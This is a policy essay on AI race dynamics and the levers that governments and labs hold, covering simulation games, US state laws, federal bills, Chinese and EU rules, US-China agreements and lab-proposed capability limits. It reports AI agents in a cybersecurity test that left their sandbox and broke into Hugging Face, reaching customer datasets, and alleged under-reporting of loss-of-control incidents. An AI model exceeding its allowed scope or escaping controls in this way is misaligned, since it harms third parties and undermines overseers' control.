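Modellers have to fix the players in advance, but people in a role-playing game can change sides or merge. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants played governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would radically transform society.

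A race usually began between the companies, which stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Blocs then typically formed along national lines, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Governments sometimes nationalised companies, which was easier in China, or set up public-private partnerships, which were easier in the United States. Cooperation rarely happened without this kind of government intervention. In many games the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The exercise thus produced races between companies, between state-backed companies and between states.

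Players also stole model weights or research secrets in almost every game, and several teams often reached the most powerful level of AI at about the same time. Disrupting the chip supply slowed progress but didn't stop it.

The method limits how much one can conclude from this. An interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators, who also co-wrote the study, so "often" and "typically" reflect their memory and judgement of almost 200 hours of play. They also designed the game around a race, partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks. A player assigned the role of a Chinese company may side with the Chinese government because they think the role calls for it. Real executives have shareholders, foreign customers and lawyers to consider, and they can act in ways that are harder to play out in an afternoon's game, as when Anthropic sued its own government in 2026.

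The games are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what companies and governments will do. But they do show that a single set of players may not be suitable for modeling a whole race.

### The case for treating states as players

The simplest defence of two-state models is that they can be solved. The worked example needed four invented numbers for two rivals. A model with three American labs, three Chinese labs and two governments would need a separate level of enmity for every pair, and nobody could estimate them all. Leaving companies out is reasonable if including them wouldn't change the answer. That may well be true for a moratorium or a threat of sabotage, since governments make those decisions. It is much less likely to be true for the safety precautions that labs choose themselves.

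A stronger defence of the two-state model is that governments will take over the labs as the stakes rise. A government that merged its labs would end the domestic rivalry, and the model would become accurate. In the worked example, the leader's safety would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. Even if the merger alarmed the foreign rival and raised its enmity from 0.9 to 1, the leader's safety would still be 0.30. The gain would disappear if the foreign government merged its own labs in response and cut the American lead from 0.3 to 0.18.

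The timing of a government takeover matters as much as its likelihood. Gan assumes that danger grows with capability and that capability grows fastest at the end of the race, so three-quarters of the danger in the 18-month race falls in the last three months. If this is roughly right, a government that spent a year merging its labs would still be in charge when most of the danger arose. But it would inherit models the labs had built while racing each other, with whatever safety research they had found time to do.

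## Which levers governments and companies hold over frontier AI

A government can influence what its labs build and release without taking them over. Leverage, the ability to change what a developer does, is separate from owning a capability. New York will soon be able to fine OpenAI and Anthropic, though both are based in San Francisco. France has a capable lab in Mistral, but that gives it no say over either American company.

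The table shows who held which levers in December 2026. Supplier countries are those the chip supply chain depends on, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan.

| Lever | United States and China | US states | European Union | Supplier countries | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License a model | China for public services; the US informally | No | No | No | No |
| Block a release | Yes | Through a court order | In its own market | In their own markets | Only their own models |
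| Audit | Yes, though US law is thin | Illinois from 2028 | Yes | If the lab agrees | If the lab agrees |
| Cut off chips or cloud | Mainly the US | No | Through members such as the Netherlands | Yes, often at great cost | Chip and cloud suppliers, within their contracts |
| Sue or fine | Yes | Yes | Yes | In their own courts | Yes, including governments |
| Agree on limits | With each other | In a settlement with a lab | With other states | With other states | With each other, if competition law allows |

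### State laws and a lawsuit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and, according to Morrison Foerster, was the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

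CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. This approach lets companies decide much of what their frameworks contain. A lab that publishes a modest framework and follows it may satisfy the law, regardless of what its models can do.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cybersecurity test. KQED reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

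SB 53 fit this incident poorly. Its definition of a critical incident covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The complaint calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, NPR). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes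 after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If a court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the total would be about $265,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta is also asking for any profits from the alleged practices and for an order to stop them. The order could change how OpenAI tests its models everywhere, since the company is unlikely to maintain separate safeguards for California.

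States without a frontier lab have acted too. Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Florida has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they hid ChatGPT's risks from users (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

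Companies can also take states to court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes xAI's attempt to block a law that makes developers disclose what data they train on. The company argues that the law destroys its trade secrets.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could take much of this power away from the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

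In July the two were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws.

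- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which seems to describe the attack on Hugging Face well.

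The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that deals with the speed of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has one Republican backer.

A government with the power to block releases also needs people who can judge which ones to block. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing an earlier proposal, points out that such a power is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. The White House has chosen private assessment for now. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October, has given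 frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### China's rules on AI services

Since August 2023, China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes this as accountability through centralised monitoring. In practice the process works much like a licence, because a company that hasn't completed it cannot launch a chatbot without legal risk.

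These rules put few limits on what a lab trains. They exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, and they mostly regulate what a service presents to its users. California's law restricts releases much less but covers more of a company's internal activity, because it asks large developers to manage catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use.

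### How far the EU can reach

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. It can evaluate a model, ask the company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

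Suppose complying with a rule would cost a lab $100 million in delays and staff time. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so even the certainty of being fined wouldn't justify that cost. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, so even a 10% chance of it would outweigh the cost of complying. New York also has influence beyond its fines, because labs care about lawsuits and their reputation.

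European regulators' reach over an AI company depends on the company wanting European customers. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, then restored it four weeks later with an age check and a way for users to opt out of having their data used for training. When the same authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights.

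A company can also withhold its products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. The EU can keep a model out of its market or set terms for entry, but neither stops the developer from training it elsewhere.

### Whether development would move elsewhere

Opponents of regulation often argue that no country can regulate AI alone:

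1. A strict rule makes developing AI in one country more costly.
2. Developers can move to a country without the rule.
3. The rule therefore changes where companies develop AI, but not what they develop.

The evidence that companies would leave is weak. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which 16% of AI start-ups said they were considering halting AI development or moving abroad because of the planned EU AI Act. That figure combines two responses, and considering a move is much easier than making one. Start-ups also have less to move than a frontier lab.

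The premise that developers can move is true of some things a lab needs and false of others. The times below are rough estimates.

| What would have to move | How long it might take | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Weeks or months | Governments that look past the legal address, as China did with Manus |
| Cloud contracts | Weeks, if another provider has spare chips | Long commitments and a shortage of large clusters |
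| Staff | Months | Visas, families and travel bans |
| Data centres | Years | Electricity, permits and construction |
| Chip supply | Years | Export licences and a handful of suppliers |
| Customers | They stay where they are | A lab can only give them up |

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why hardware is much easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Governments can detect large clusters, count the chips and withhold them, whereas anyone can copy a file.

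A rule is hard to escape if it applies to something a lab can't move. A lab that left California for Nevada would escape little if Californians still used its products. If the US government limited the size of training runs, a lab that moved to another country would still need American permission to get advanced chips there. A small country that banned large training runs on its own territory would have much less effect, because a foreign lab could rent machines in a neighboring country.

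Leverage from chips will probably weaken over time. Chinese companies are building up their own supply, and Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

The argument is stronger when it doesn't depend on anyone moving. If American labs had to slow down, labs already working in China could overtake them. A two-week safety test would hardly matter with a lead of several months, but a two-year halt could use up the whole lead. China's shortage of chips would slow its labs' progress, as would having fewer new American models to distil. The risk therefore depends on how long a rule would delay American labs compared with their lead. A country that imposes long delays alone has to accept that a rival may get ahead, but this doesn't mean it can't regulate alone.

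### What other countries can do

The United States and China are each gathering partners. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led group working on AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which began with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks. It has minerals used in AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres, and it signed a deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia.

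Washington may not let Kazakhstan deal with both sides for long. The State Department said countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while joining initiatives that advance "a competing vision for super intelligence", using the administration's preferred term for AI. Kazakhstan's resources may win it better terms from both sides, but they influence where companies build data centres much more than what models those companies train.

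Tran suggests a more ambitious role for "technological swing states" such as South Korea, Singapore and India. If the United States and China do not trust each other's claims about their AI models, a capable third country could check them. Outsiders cannot learn much about a model by inspecting its workings, so trust has to come from audits and certificates.

This could be useful if the two governments ever agreed on a limit that somebody had to verify. But an auditor needs access to the labs, and neither government is likely to give it to a country the other could pressure. Washington could threaten Singapore's chip supply, for example. Countries have more influence when they combine their markets, as EU members do, because a lab can ignore Italy alone more easily than all 27 members.

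### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The United States and China have agreed in writing to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China published the same two commitments in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

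The US and Chinese documents use different terms for the technology. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". This may be only branding, but negotiators who use different terms could also disagree about which systems a future agreement covers.

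The American fact sheet also doesn't define an incident. Before the summit, US officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The attack on Hugging Face might or might not qualify, since an American lab's agents attacked another company in the United States. Neither government promised to limit what its labs build. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

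The understanding reached in Shenzhen in November is vaguer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the day after Trump and Xi met. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

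If a general launches an operation and an AI system then picks and attacks targets by itself, that breaks the rule requiring human control over any decision, but not the one requiring it only for launching a major operation. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

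The agreements may still help. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts thought the September summit mattered because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Limits agreed between companies

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would rise over time and that a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

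OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring this with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word that actually comes next (strictly, to each token). If these probabilities are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

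Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab at the limit could keep improving its models this way with little change in their perplexity.

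Even with a better measure, an agreement between labs would be hard to enforce. OpenAI cannot inspect Anthropic's unreleased models without permission, and neither can fine the other. A court might not enforce the agreement, because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products, so the labs would probably want the government's approval first. Cloud companies could refuse to serve a lab that broke the agreement, but Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic and develop competing models themselves. Labs that never signed, including Chinese ones, could carry on as before.

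Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could turn a limit that the labs had worked out into a legal requirement, and its evaluators could check unreleased models. Both powers would cover every lab subject to American law, including labs that had not signed on to the limit.

Beijing would have to do the same for its own labs, and the two governments could both commit to it in an agreement. But that agreement would not bind Mistral in Paris, and Google DeepMind's work in London would also come under British law. The agreement could not recall weights that developers had already published. Unless it limited development itself, OpenAI and Anthropic would also be as free to race each other as they are now. Even with a limit, each government would need to know what its labs were doing privately, and California is still arguing with OpenAI about how many incidents the company left out.
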